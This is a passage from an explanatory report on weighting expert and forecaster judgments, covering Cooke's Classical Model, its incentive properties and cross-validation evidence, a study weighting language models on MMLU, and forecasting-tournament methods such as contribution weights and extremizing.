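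C is the most informative expert but gets almost no weight. When four, five or six true values fall outside the 90% ranges, spread as evenly as possible, statistical accuracy is 0.10, 0.014 or 0.0018, respectively. Each extra miss divides statistical accuracy by seven or eight, so an expert would have to be seven or eight times as informative to make up for it. According to Cooke, informativeness within a panel typically varies by a factor of less than three, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude.

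More test questions make the weights more extreme, because the p-value measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, which grows with the number of questions even if the expert is no worse. If A and C had the same shares on 20 questions, A's statistical accuracy would be 0.24 and C's would be 0.0000014. (A's score falls because having no true values outside the ranges on that many questions suggests underconfidence.) In the previous section, by contrast, a forecaster with 50% more error variance still deserved 40% of the weight.

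The model also gives zero weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. According to Cooke, the analyst can fix the cutoff at a value such as 0.05 or 0.01, set it low enough to include everyone, or optimise it. To optimise it, the analyst tries each possible cutoff, scores the resulting combination on the test questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of the two scores. In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 removes C and changes little, while one of 0.2 leaves only A. The analyst could instead search directly for the weights that make the combination score best. Cooke rejects this because the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well individual experts performed, and because it might encourage experts to game the system.

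Three versions of the weights are in common use:

- Global weights use an expert's average informativeness over all the test questions, with an optimised cutoff.
- Item weights use the expert's informativeness on the question at hand, also with an optimised cutoff. If B were unsure about one question and gave a range with an informativeness of 0.3, B's weight on it would fall from 21% to 6%. This helps only if experts know which questions they are unsure about.
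- Non-optimised weights keep every expert in, as in the table.

The weights can be concentrated in a few experts. In a study of the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 test questions and then estimated the damage from invasive species that arrived on ships. Colson and Cooke report that the experts' statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to less than two in a billion. Two experts received weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other seven received zero. The cutoff made little difference, because those seven would have shared less than 1% of the weight without it. Across 33 studies, one expert received all the weight in 13 studies with item weights and in 15 with global weights.

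An expert with zero weight can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the range for each question. In Hanea and Nane's example from a panel on melting ice sheets, removing one such expert cut the statistical accuracy of the combined judgments from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Do the weights encourage honest answers?

A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts maximise their expected score by stating their true beliefs, and only by doing so. The Classical Model has this property asymptotically, as the number of test questions grows without limit. Experts who state narrower ranges than they believe should expect too many true values to fall outside them. With enough questions, their statistical accuracy will drop below the cutoff and they will get no weight, however informative they are. Informativeness has no upper limit, so without a cutoff an expert could in principle offset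 any loss of accuracy with extremely narrow ranges. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, note that the theory requires some cutoff but doesn't determine its value. Colson and Cooke point out in their cross-validation paper that the proof of this asymptotic property doesn't cover non-optimised weights.

Ten questions are far from the limit. Counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 earn the top score of 0.83, although only 80% of the expert's 90% ranges contained the truth. The same shares on 100 questions would score 0.03. With ten questions, an expert can therefore raise the expected product of statistical accuracy and informativeness by stating slightly narrower ranges than they believe. Suppose an expert's honest answer to each of ten questions about percentages is 30, 50, 70, and that these beliefs are correct and bell-shaped. Honest answers have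 an expected statistical accuracy of about 0.44 and an informativeness of 0.55. If the expert instead states 34.4, 50, 65.6, which is really an 80% range, the expected statistical accuracy falls to 0.36 but the informativeness rises to 0.76. The expected product rises from 0.24 to 0.27.

The guarantee also applies only to the overall shares, not to each answer. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about each variable. An extreme example suggests that they don't. Suppose an expert is asked for ten percentages that everyone knows lie between 5 and 95. The expert answers 1, 98, 99 to four of them, which puts the truth in the second interval, and 1, 2, 99 to another four, which puts it in the third. Answers of 97, 98, 99 and 1, 2, 3 to the last two put one truth in each outer interval. This expert gets the top score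 of 0.83 and an informativeness above 1.5 without knowing anything about the subject. Any analyst would notice such answers, but milder versions would be harder to spot.

In defence, Cooke argues that rules for scoring each answer separately reward honesty but don't necessarily reward quality. Nane and Cooke imagine two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts, spread evenly over ten probabilities of rain from 5% to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster says. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second forecaster gets a much better Brier score despite stating badly inaccurate probabilities, which Nane and Cooke see as a flaw in the rule. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right on 99% of days with the second forecaster and 75% with the first, so the forecaster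 with the better Brier score is more useful, at least for that decision.

### Averaging distributions or percentiles

Once the analyst has the weights, the combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier, but the result can be very different. Suppose one expert thinks a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and another thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 11. With equal weights, averaging the distributions puts half the probability in each range, and the combined 90% range runs from 0.1 to 10.9. Averaging the percentiles puts all the probability between 5 and 6, a range both experts rule out, with 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 5.05, 5.5 and 5.95.

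When the analyst averages percentiles, the combined range is only as wide as the experts' average range, however much they disagree about where it should be. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler argued for this method in 2013 because averaged distributions can be too wide. That is a concern if each expert's own range is about right, but most experts' ranges are too narrow. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, only 87 of about 320 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. When overconfident experts disagree, averaging their distributions widens the combined range and partly corrects for their overconfidence, while averaging percentiles does not. With equal weights, averaged percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while averaged distributions never fell below about 0.04. Neither method used the test questions to set weights, so neither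 had an advantage in this comparison.

### What makes a good test question

The test questions should be as similar as possible to the questions of interest, because skill has to carry over from one to the other. Colson and Cooke warn against general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on these than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they judge quantities in their own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens with teachers and students at a technical training institution. On technical questions, the teachers were significantly better than the students on both statistical accuracy and informativeness.

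Hanea and Nane recommend, above all, test questions about the study's own subject whose answers will come out soon after the study. The Great Lakes experts, for example, estimated a year's fish catches and sportfishing spending before the official figures were out. The next best options are past values from the same subject or future values from a related one. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices before weighting their estimates of future changes. Past values from a related subject are a last resort, but sometimes nothing else is available. When a parasite appeared in a species of oyster for the first time, analysts had to use questions about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

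The test questions should also have the same format as the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The test questions should make experts reason under uncertainty, not just recall facts. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the panel has a full day and no more than 35 questions of interest.

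A drawback of relevant questions is that their answers often depend on each other. Suppose the test questions ask about economic growth in ten countries in the same year, and an unexpected recession hits all of them. Nearly all the true values will fall in the lowest interval. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will then score badly, because the p-value is calculated as if the misses were independent, when the same recession caused them all.

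Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, measured how much related test questions distort calibration scores. With strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated simulated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have. In three real studies on political violence, conflict and the economy, 18 to 21 test questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes corrected scores, but they depend on estimating how related the questions are. With only one set of true values, an analyst can't fully separate a surprise that affected every question from an expert's own bias. Adding more questions of the same kind has a limited benefit. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in how the truth departs from the expert's expectations, no number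 of questions carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

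## Do performance weights beat equal weights on expert panels?

On most expert panels with published data, performance weights beat equal weights on test questions that the analyst held back. The advantage is much smaller there than on the questions used to set the weights. It comes from narrower ranges, which are somewhat less statistically accurate.

### The first tests

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 Classical Model studies whose data Cooke and Goossens published in 2008. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* gives two reasons to discount this result. Cooke and Goossens scored both methods on the questions used to set the weights, and they measured success by the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness, which is also the formula for the weights.

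Clemen tried a fairer test the same year. He removed one test question, set the experts' weights using the others, predicted the missing answer with those weights, and repeated this for each question. According to Colson and Cooke, who review these early tests, performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies that Clemen examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng then applied the same procedure to 28 studies and found performance weights significantly better, but when they extended it to 40 studies in 2009, they found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke add that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published ones, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against EXCALIBUR, the standard software for the Classical Model.

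Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert did badly on raises that expert's weight just when the combination has to predict the answer to that question. His example is a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gave heads an 80% chance on every toss, and another gave it 20%. They did equally well, so they get equal weights and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one of the tails leaves five heads and four tails, which makes the first expert look better. With weights proportional to the probability each expert gave to the observed tosses, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives tails only 32%. The same happens to heads when one of the heads is removed, so the combination gives the missing result 32% all ten times.

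The example is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on an exactly even split. Since the tosses are independent, leaving one out correctly measures, on average over many sets of ten, how well weights from nine tosses predict a tenth. This reasoning works for scores that add up question by question, but statistical accuracy is a single score for a whole set of answers, so leaving one out could still distort it. Colson and Cooke also point out that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, which makes the test noisy but is just as much a weakness of the weights.

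### Larger tests

Later tests held back more questions at a time. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 test questions each, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible way of dividing the questions in 62 studies. Performance weights did better in 45 of those studies.

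Colson and Cooke reused Eggstaff's program after correcting some errors and checking it against EXCALIBUR. They applied it to 33 newer studies, setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set the weights. On the held-back questions they won in 26, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

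When performance weights were tested on held-back questions, the size of their advantage over equal weights fell much more than their number of wins. Colson and Cooke divided the combined score from performance weights by the score from equal weights in each study. The geometric mean of these ratios was 3.36 on the questions that set the weights and 1.44 on held-back questions. The Great Lakes panel, where two of the nine experts shared all the weight, is an extreme case. On the original questions, its combined score was 0.19 with performance weights and 0.01 with equal weights. On held-back questions, the two methods scored almost the same, with a ratio of 1.02. Across the studies, the ratio on held-back questions ranged from 0.44 for a panel labelled San Diego to about 7.5 for a panel with five experts and eight questions.

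*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the 49, and the typical ratio was 1.63. The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

Most of the people who ran these evaluations were close to the method. Cooke helped devise the Classical Model and co-wrote the two most recent tests, and Mazzuchi worked on both Eggstaff's test and the latest one. The less favourable early results came from Clemen and from Lin and Cheng. The data are public, so anyone can check the results, but doing so has proved difficult. Flandoli and colleagues wrote their own program and generally found that performance weights did better on five data sets, but their figures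 also differ from EXCALIBUR's.

### Narrower ranges, lower accuracy

In the 49 studies, statistical accuracy on held-back questions averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Performance weights still scored higher overall because their combinations were more informative. In the earlier set of 33 studies, they were about twice as informative as equal-weight combinations, which roughly corresponds to ranges half as wide. Multiplying this factor of two by the accuracy ratio, 0.43/0.54, gives about 1.6, close to the ratio of 1.63 that Cooke and colleagues report.

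Cooke and colleagues think this barely reduces accuracy, since a perfectly calibrated expert should average 0.5. But the loss may be larger because the test sets are tiny. A panel with ten test questions has only two held back, and on two questions a perfectly calibrated combination averages about 0.56. If misses fall evenly on both sides, the 90% ranges contain the truth about 88% of the time for a combination that averages 0.54, but only about 74% of the time for one that averages 0.43. These percentages are rough because some panels have more questions.

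The combined score can also reward overconfidence on such small sets. The expert from the previous section would honestly answer 30, 50, 70 about a percentage. Stating 37.4, 50, 62.6 instead, which is really a 70% range, raises the expected product of the two scores on two questions from 0.31 to 0.38. Part of the measured advantage of performance weights could therefore come from rewarding ranges that are too narrow.

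A different measure of success would help to settle this. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses the log score, which depends on how much probability a forecast placed near the true value. On the 45 older studies, it compares a Bayesian way of combining experts with both equal weights and the Classical Model. The probability that the Bayesian method has the higher average score is 0.999 against equal weights but only 0.66 against the Classical Model. This suggests that the Classical Model also beats equal weights on the log score. But only the test questions have known answers, so the same questions were used to set the weights and to score the forecasts, and the comparison probably overstates how well the weights perform.

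The choice of measure can matter a lot. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applies five measures to 6,864 estimates from the 49 studies and finds that they behave differently.

### Dependence on one good expert

The gain from performance weights depends mainly on whether the panel includes a very good expert. The typical out-of-sample ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was below. The ratio was also higher in studies where the best expert received all the weight (2.0) than in the others (1.4). Colson and Cooke found almost no relationship between the ratio and the number of test questions in a study, and only a weak one with the number of experts.

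This is useful because an analyst knows the best expert's score before combining any answers to the client's questions. If nobody scored well, equal weights do almost as well as performance weights. Colson and Cooke suggest cross-validating each study and using equal weights where performance weights do worse. With ten questions, though, that choice would itself be noisy.

Finding the good expert can also be hard. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights on 13 of the questions and checked them on the other three, repeating this for all 560 possible splits. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split. Seven of those eight had a weight of zero in some splits and 1 in others, so the choice of which three questions to leave out could determine whether an expert was ignored or decided the panel's answer alone.

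Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights. This is an important limitation for a client, who gets only one set, because some of the 560 sets could be poor even if their average performance is good.

De Nooy's undergraduate thesis at Delft, *Cooke's Classical Model* (2025), tested stability differently, by removing one expert or one question at a time from each of the 49 studies and recalculating the statistical accuracy of the combined answers. Results were more stable on larger panels, while adding test questions had a weaker and less consistent effect. Overall, optimised performance weights gave more stable scores than equal weights. This is consistent with the ice-sheet result, because removing an expert with no weight usually changes little, and a combination can keep a similar score even when its weight moves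 from one expert to another.

### Gains in point forecasts

Many clients want a single best estimate, which the Classical Model doesn't directly reward. Cooke and colleagues tested whether its weights improve such estimates anyway. They compared the plain average of the experts' medians with the medians of two combined distributions, one weighting the experts equally and the other weighting them by performance. The error of the plain average was typically 1.46 times as large as the error with equal weights and 1.65 times as large as the error with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, which correspond to cutting the plain average's error by about 32% and 39%.

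Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining distributions, which doesn't require test questions. The weights contribute a factor of 1.65/1.46, or 1.13, so they reduce the remaining error by about 12%. A question from a panel on food-borne illness shows why the method of combining matters. It asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, because a few very high guesses can pull up an average. The median of the combined distribution is less sensitive to extreme guesses, and it was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights.

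Even the 12% is probably too high. Cooke and colleagues describe no split between training and test questions for this comparison, which covers 570 of the 580 questions, so the weights appear to have been tested on the same questions used to set them. The gain from equally weighted distributions doesn't have this problem, because equal weights aren't fitted to the answers. However, the comparison leaves out ten questions where the performance-weighted median was exactly right, which works against performance weights. In an earlier draft, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) gave improvements of 58% and 29%, which would put the contribution of the weights at a factor of 1.22.

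In Eggstaff's out-of-sample test of point forecasts, the median from performance weights was closer to the truth than the median from equal weights in 74% of 75 million predictions. That total overstates the amount of evidence, because the predictions reuse the same questions in different splits. The number of splits doubles with each extra question, so the studies with the most questions dominate the total. If each held-back question counts as one prediction, a single study with 22 questions, the most in Eggstaff's data, would supply about 46 million of them.

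### Are the differences in skill real?

In 2015, the journal *Risk Analysis* published an exchange on whether weighting experts is worthwhile. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, criticised the Classical Model. They favoured having experts discuss their differences and reach a joint view, and they wanted studies to check the weights on the questions that clients actually ask. According to *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018), opponents of performance weights argued that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure.

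Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. They answered that only experiments could settle the matter. Winkler, another commentator, questioned the priority the Classical Model gives to statistical accuracy, writing that "in most cases, informativeness is more important than calibration". Hanea and colleagues disagree because they see no value in confidence that isn't well calibrated. This disagreement matters in practice because, in later cross-validation, performance weights lost some accuracy but gained a lot of informativeness, which is a better trade-off on Winkler's view than on that of Hanea and colleagues.

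Cooke and colleagues later tested whether the differences between experts are more than luck. For a panel of 15 experts, they randomly dealt the 15 answers to each question to 15 imaginary experts. They did this 1,000 times for each panel and compared the imaginary experts' scores with the real ones. If the real differences were only luck, which Cooke and colleagues call the random expert hypothesis, shuffling the answers should make no systematic difference to the scores.

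Shuffling changes the panel's average statistical accuracy if a few experts account for most of the misses. Suppose two experts answer ten questions, and the true value falls outside the first expert's 90% range twice and the second's eight times. The first expert's statistical accuracy is at most 0.83 and the second's is almost zero, so the average is at most about 0.42. If shuffling leaves each imaginary expert with five misses, both score at most 0.014. Real differences in skill therefore raise the panel's average above that of shuffled panels.

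In 20 of the 49 panels, the real average was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. The real average beat the median shuffled version in 42 panels. Across all the panels, the probability of getting results this high by luck is about three in a trillion. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

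This is strong evidence that experts differ, at least during a single session, but we can't tell from it whether the difference reflects lasting skill or a problem that affected someone all day. For example, an expert who misunderstood the answer format would do badly throughout, just as one with poor judgment would.

Equal weights can beat performance weights even when experts differ in skill, if the organiser can't estimate the differences well enough. That happened with the two forecasters whose error variances were 1 and 1.5 when the organiser had only ten past cases. So although the data reject the random expert hypothesis, it doesn't follow that performance weights are better. Cooke and colleagues draw that further conclusion because they argue that the hypothesis would have to be true if equal weights were at least as good.

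The tiny probability doesn't make the argument sound, because it comes from pooling 49 panels and 580 questions. The analyst of a single panel has about 12 questions to work out who the good experts are. On the ice-sheet panel, this was too few to keep the weights from jumping between 0 and 1. The shuffling test answers Bolger and Rowe's doubt about whether experts differ at all, but out-of-sample tests are needed to show whether an analyst can use those differences. Performance weights do better in those tests too, but by a much smaller margin.

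### Tests by other groups

Hanea and colleagues tried the Classical Model on volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The participants estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, discussed them, and then revised their estimates. In the one year with enough data, the researchers weighted the members of a group of the previous year's best performers. The weights slightly improved the group's Brier score, but the improvement was not statistically significant and was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Because the group had already been selected for accuracy, weighting may have had little room to improve its forecasts.

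In the same study, among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, those who gave narrower ranges around their probabilities were not significantly more accurate or better calibrated. A confidence score therefore can't replace a score for accuracy or calibration, and an organiser who rewards confidence alone could favour people who are no more accurate than the rest.

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tested the model on 58 experts in eight groups. The experts answered 13 questions about future monitoring of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find at a particular reef. The median group's statistical accuracy was 0.36 both with equal weights and with most versions of performance weights. Its informativeness rose from 1.14 with equal weights to between 1.5 and 1.7 with optimised performance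 weights. For some groups, however, the best estimates from optimised weights were less accurate than the median individual's.

Hemming and colleagues stress that performance weights do not guarantee improvement, and that they tested the weights only on the same questions used to set them. They also found that a small technical choice could affect the scores more than the weights did. Two questions asked for counts, and the true answer to both was zero. The software needs three distinct percentile values, so they replaced experts' zeros with tiny positive numbers, as low as 0.00001. A true value of zero then counted as a miss even for an expert who had answered zero. When they changed the true values to 0.000011, the median statistical accuracy rose above 0.53 for every method except averaging percentiles.

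### Evidence since 2022

Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) tried to make performance weights more reliable by applying shrinkage, in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*. For each of two panels, they calculated the weights from ten questions and scored the results on the remaining questions. On the first panel, shrinkage slightly raised both statistical accuracy, from 0.750 to 0.759, and informativeness, from 1.04 to 1.08. On the second, informativeness rose from 0.24 to 0.28, but statistical accuracy fell from 0.015 to 0.004. The test wasn't fully out-of-sample, because they also used some of the held-back questions to help determine how much to shrink. Two panels on which statistical accuracy moved in opposite directions are weak evidence about whether shrinkage helps the Classical Model in general.

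Related test questions also make weights unreliable. Calleo recalculated the weights in 45 published studies on the assumption that the questions carried only 50% to 80% as much information as independent ones. More than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies, depending on the figure assumed.

Related questions could also make cross-validation look too favourable. If all the test questions concern the same recession and one expert happened to foresee it, that expert will do well both on the questions used to set the weights and on those held back. The weights will then do well in cross-validation even if the expert has no special skill on the client's questions.

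In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) applied the idea to panels of language models. Each model gave a probability for every option in two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The researchers used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the other 80% to test them. Their method penalizes poor performance less severely than the Classical Model does. A model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so a model that typically gives them 80% gets twice the weight of one that gives them 40%.

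| Panel and questions | Equal weights | Performance weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models, MMLU | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Three similar models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Performance weights improved accuracy over equal weights more on the mixed panel, where the models differed more in quality. Adding four models to the original three made equal weighting less accurate on both sets of questions, while the accuracy of performance weighting stayed about the same. But performance weights never beat the best single model by as much as one percentage point, and on MMLU-Pro the mixed panel did slightly worse than that model alone. Much of their advantage over equal weights therefore came from limiting the influence of weaker models, which could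 also have been done by leaving those models out.

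## What do forecasting tournaments show about weighting by past accuracy?

In forecasting tournaments, crowds weighted by past accuracy usually beat unweighted crowds, but by a small margin. Such a gain is easier to detect in tournaments than in expert panels, because tournaments can score people on a hundred or more questions instead of about ten. Tournaments also show that choosing who takes part, or making the crowd's average more extreme, can improve a forecast more than weighting does.

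### Building a track record

Most tournaments use a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score that counting "yes" alone would give, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 70% about an event that happens is off by 0.3 on "yes" and by 0.3 on "no", for a score of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.98. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5 every time.

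Unlike the Classical Model, the Brier score rewards honesty on every question. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 by saying so. Saying 50% or 100% gives a worse (higher) expected score, 0.50 or 0.60 respectively.

The largest public records come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Each season lasted about nine months and produced between 85 and 147 resolved questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership within four months. Participants could change their forecasts until a question resolved. The project scored each participant's current forecast every day and averaged the daily scores. If someone said 60% for the first half of a question's life and 90% for the second half, and the event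 happened, the daily scores would be 0.32 and then 0.02, for an average of 0.17.

Raw average scores can mislead because forecasters choose which questions to answer and when. Someone who picks easy questions, or waits until the outcome is nearly clear, will score well without much skill. Researchers therefore compare each person with others on the same question, and some also adjust for how much time was left when the person made the forecast.

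### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Forecasters' rankings only partly persist from one season to the next. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared the rankings of Good Judgment Project forecasters in consecutive seasons. Among people who stated probabilities directly, the correlation between one season's ranking and the next was 0.38. At that correlation, someone at the 90th percentile one season would be at about the 65th the next, on average. The true persistence is probably higher, because the comparison leaves out the top 2%, who moved to elite teams as "superforecasters".

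The correlation was only 0.20 among prediction-market traders, who buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Atanasov and colleagues expected market rankings to be less reliable, because a single large bet can account for much of a trader's profit.

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, provides some evidence on how many questions a useful record needs. A research team, SAGE, followed 326 volunteers through 188 questions in 2018 and 547 paid online workers through 398 questions in 2019. The team estimated skill in three ways. A simple score compared people's accuracy on the same questions, and a second score also adjusted for timing. The most elaborate method used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that also gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

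SAGE then checked how much of the variation between people's accuracy on later questions it could explain, using these scores together with activity levels, test results and demographics:

| Group and record | Simple score | Adjusted for timing | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, after 80 resolved questions | 34% | 41% | 57% |
| Paid workers, after 200 resolved questions | 41% | 48% | 53% |

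When no past forecasts were available, intelligence tests, thinking style, political knowledge and demographics explained 14% of the variation among the volunteers and 11% among the paid workers. Past performance became a better predictor than these traits after only 20 questions had resolved. At first, the number of forecasts was the most useful part of the volunteers' records, and it partly reflects how often they updated. Their estimated accuracy became the best predictor only after about 40 questions. Among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts per session and so differed less in activity, accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

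These counts refer to questions that had resolved, and most people had answered only some of them. The average volunteer forecast on 14 of the 188 questions over the season. An organiser who requires everyone to answer the same questions might therefore need fewer resolved questions.

Weighting forecasters by a reasonable estimate of their skill provided most of the benefit to the crowd's forecast, and estimating skill more precisely added little. SAGE ranked forecasters by their predicted skill, used the ranks as weights, and tested the weighted crowds on questions it had held back. Every weighted crowd was more accurate than the unweighted one. Among the volunteers, the improvement was small, between 0.09 and 0.16 standard deviations of the accuracy scores. Adding a track record to weights based on traits improved the volunteer crowd by at most 0.02 standard deviations, though it helped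 more with the paid workers.

### Contribution weights

An accurate forecaster may not make a crowd more accurate if the crowd already contains people who think the same way. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, propose measuring each person's contribution to the crowd's accuracy. The organiser scores the crowd's average forecast on past questions, removes one person, and scores it again. If the crowd does worse without that person, their contribution is positive. The organiser repeats this for everyone, drops people whose contributions are zero or negative, and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

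For example, suppose three people forecast two events, and both happen. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and 1, averaged over the two events. Averaging the three people's forecasts for each event gives an error of 0.144.

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own error | Crowd's error without them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 0.185 | 0.141 | −0.003 |
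| B | 90% | 40% | 0.185 | 0.141 | −0.003 |
| C | 40% | 80% | 0.200 | 0.185 | +0.041 |

C is the least accurate of the three but contributes the most, because C moves the crowd's forecast closer to the truth on the event that A and B got wrong. The contributions of A and B are slightly negative because each makes the same forecasts as the other.

The method can also remove too many people. In the example, it would drop both A and B and leave C alone, with an error of 0.200. Keeping everyone gives an error of 0.144, and dropping just one of the two gives 0.141. The method tests the removal of one person at a time, so it doesn't account for A becoming valuable once B is gone. A larger crowd with many different views is less likely to lose a whole viewpoint this way.

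Budescu and Chen tested the method on a public forecasting website, with 420 volunteers who had each answered at least 10 of 104 questions about current events. They set the weights using 103 questions, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every question. Their scoring scale runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% earns 75.

| Method | Average score |
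|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.3 |
| Equal weights for people with positive contributions | 86.5 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 83.7 |
| Weights based on individual accuracy, best 220 or so | 80.1 |
| Weights based on individual accuracy, everyone | 77.4 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between equal weighting and a perfect score. About 60% of that improvement came from choosing which forecasters to keep, and the rest from weighting those who remained. The method also did better on 71 of 90 newer questions, with weights based only on questions that had already resolved. When Budescu and Chen set separate weights for each subject, the gains on the newer questions were largest for military affairs and politics. On 16 economic questions, the weighted crowd scored worse than the unweighted one (78.6 against 83.7).

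The poor result for individual accuracy is surprising, since SAGE's accuracy weights beat equal weights. One possible reason is that participants chose their own questions, answering 23 on average, and the accuracy weights did not adjust for how hard those questions were. A person's contribution depends on how they compare with others on the same questions, so some of the advantage of contribution weights may come from adjusting for difficulty. An organiser could also adjust ordinary accuracy scores for difficulty.

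The method also needs real differences in skill. When Budescu and Chen replaced people's forecasts with random numbers that had the same average and spread on each question, the weights gave no improvement. In another test, 93 American football fans predicted the games of the 2007 season, and contribution weights made the group's forecasts about 2% worse than equal weights did. Budescu and Chen then replaced a third of the fans with simulated experts, made by capping the fans' largest errors. By the third week the experts had 90% of the weight, and over the season the mixed group's forecasts were 15% better with contribution weights than with equal weights.

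### Noise, bias and information

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues examine why methods of combining forecasts work. They split each method's effect on accuracy into three parts: bias, information and noise. In their model, an event happens if the total evidence for it, Z, is above zero. Each forecaster judges this total imperfectly, as Zₖ. Bias is the average difference between Zₖ and Z, such as a general tendency to expect too much change. Information is the covariance between Zₖ and Z, so it is high if forecasts rise and fall with the evidence. Noise is the variance in Zₖ that remains after subtracting that covariance.

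They applied the model to four years of Good Judgment Project forecasts. Plain averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people forecasting 30 days before a question resolved, the reduction in noise improved the Brier score by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 version of the scale. Averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02.

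The loss arises because plain averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Satopää and colleagues largely avoided this by averaging on a stretched scale, where the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%. For forecasts of 99% and 60%, the plain average is 79.5%, while their method gives about 90%.

An average can also be too cautious when people know different things. Imagine two forecasters who both start at 50%, and each finds a separate, independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 5.4, and say 84%. The average is still 70%, which would be right only if both had found the same clue. Organisers often correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the average towards 0 or 1. The Good Judgment Project used the formula

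extremized forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the crowd's average and a is a number fitted to past questions. With a = 1.5, the value for its ordinary teams in the final season, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

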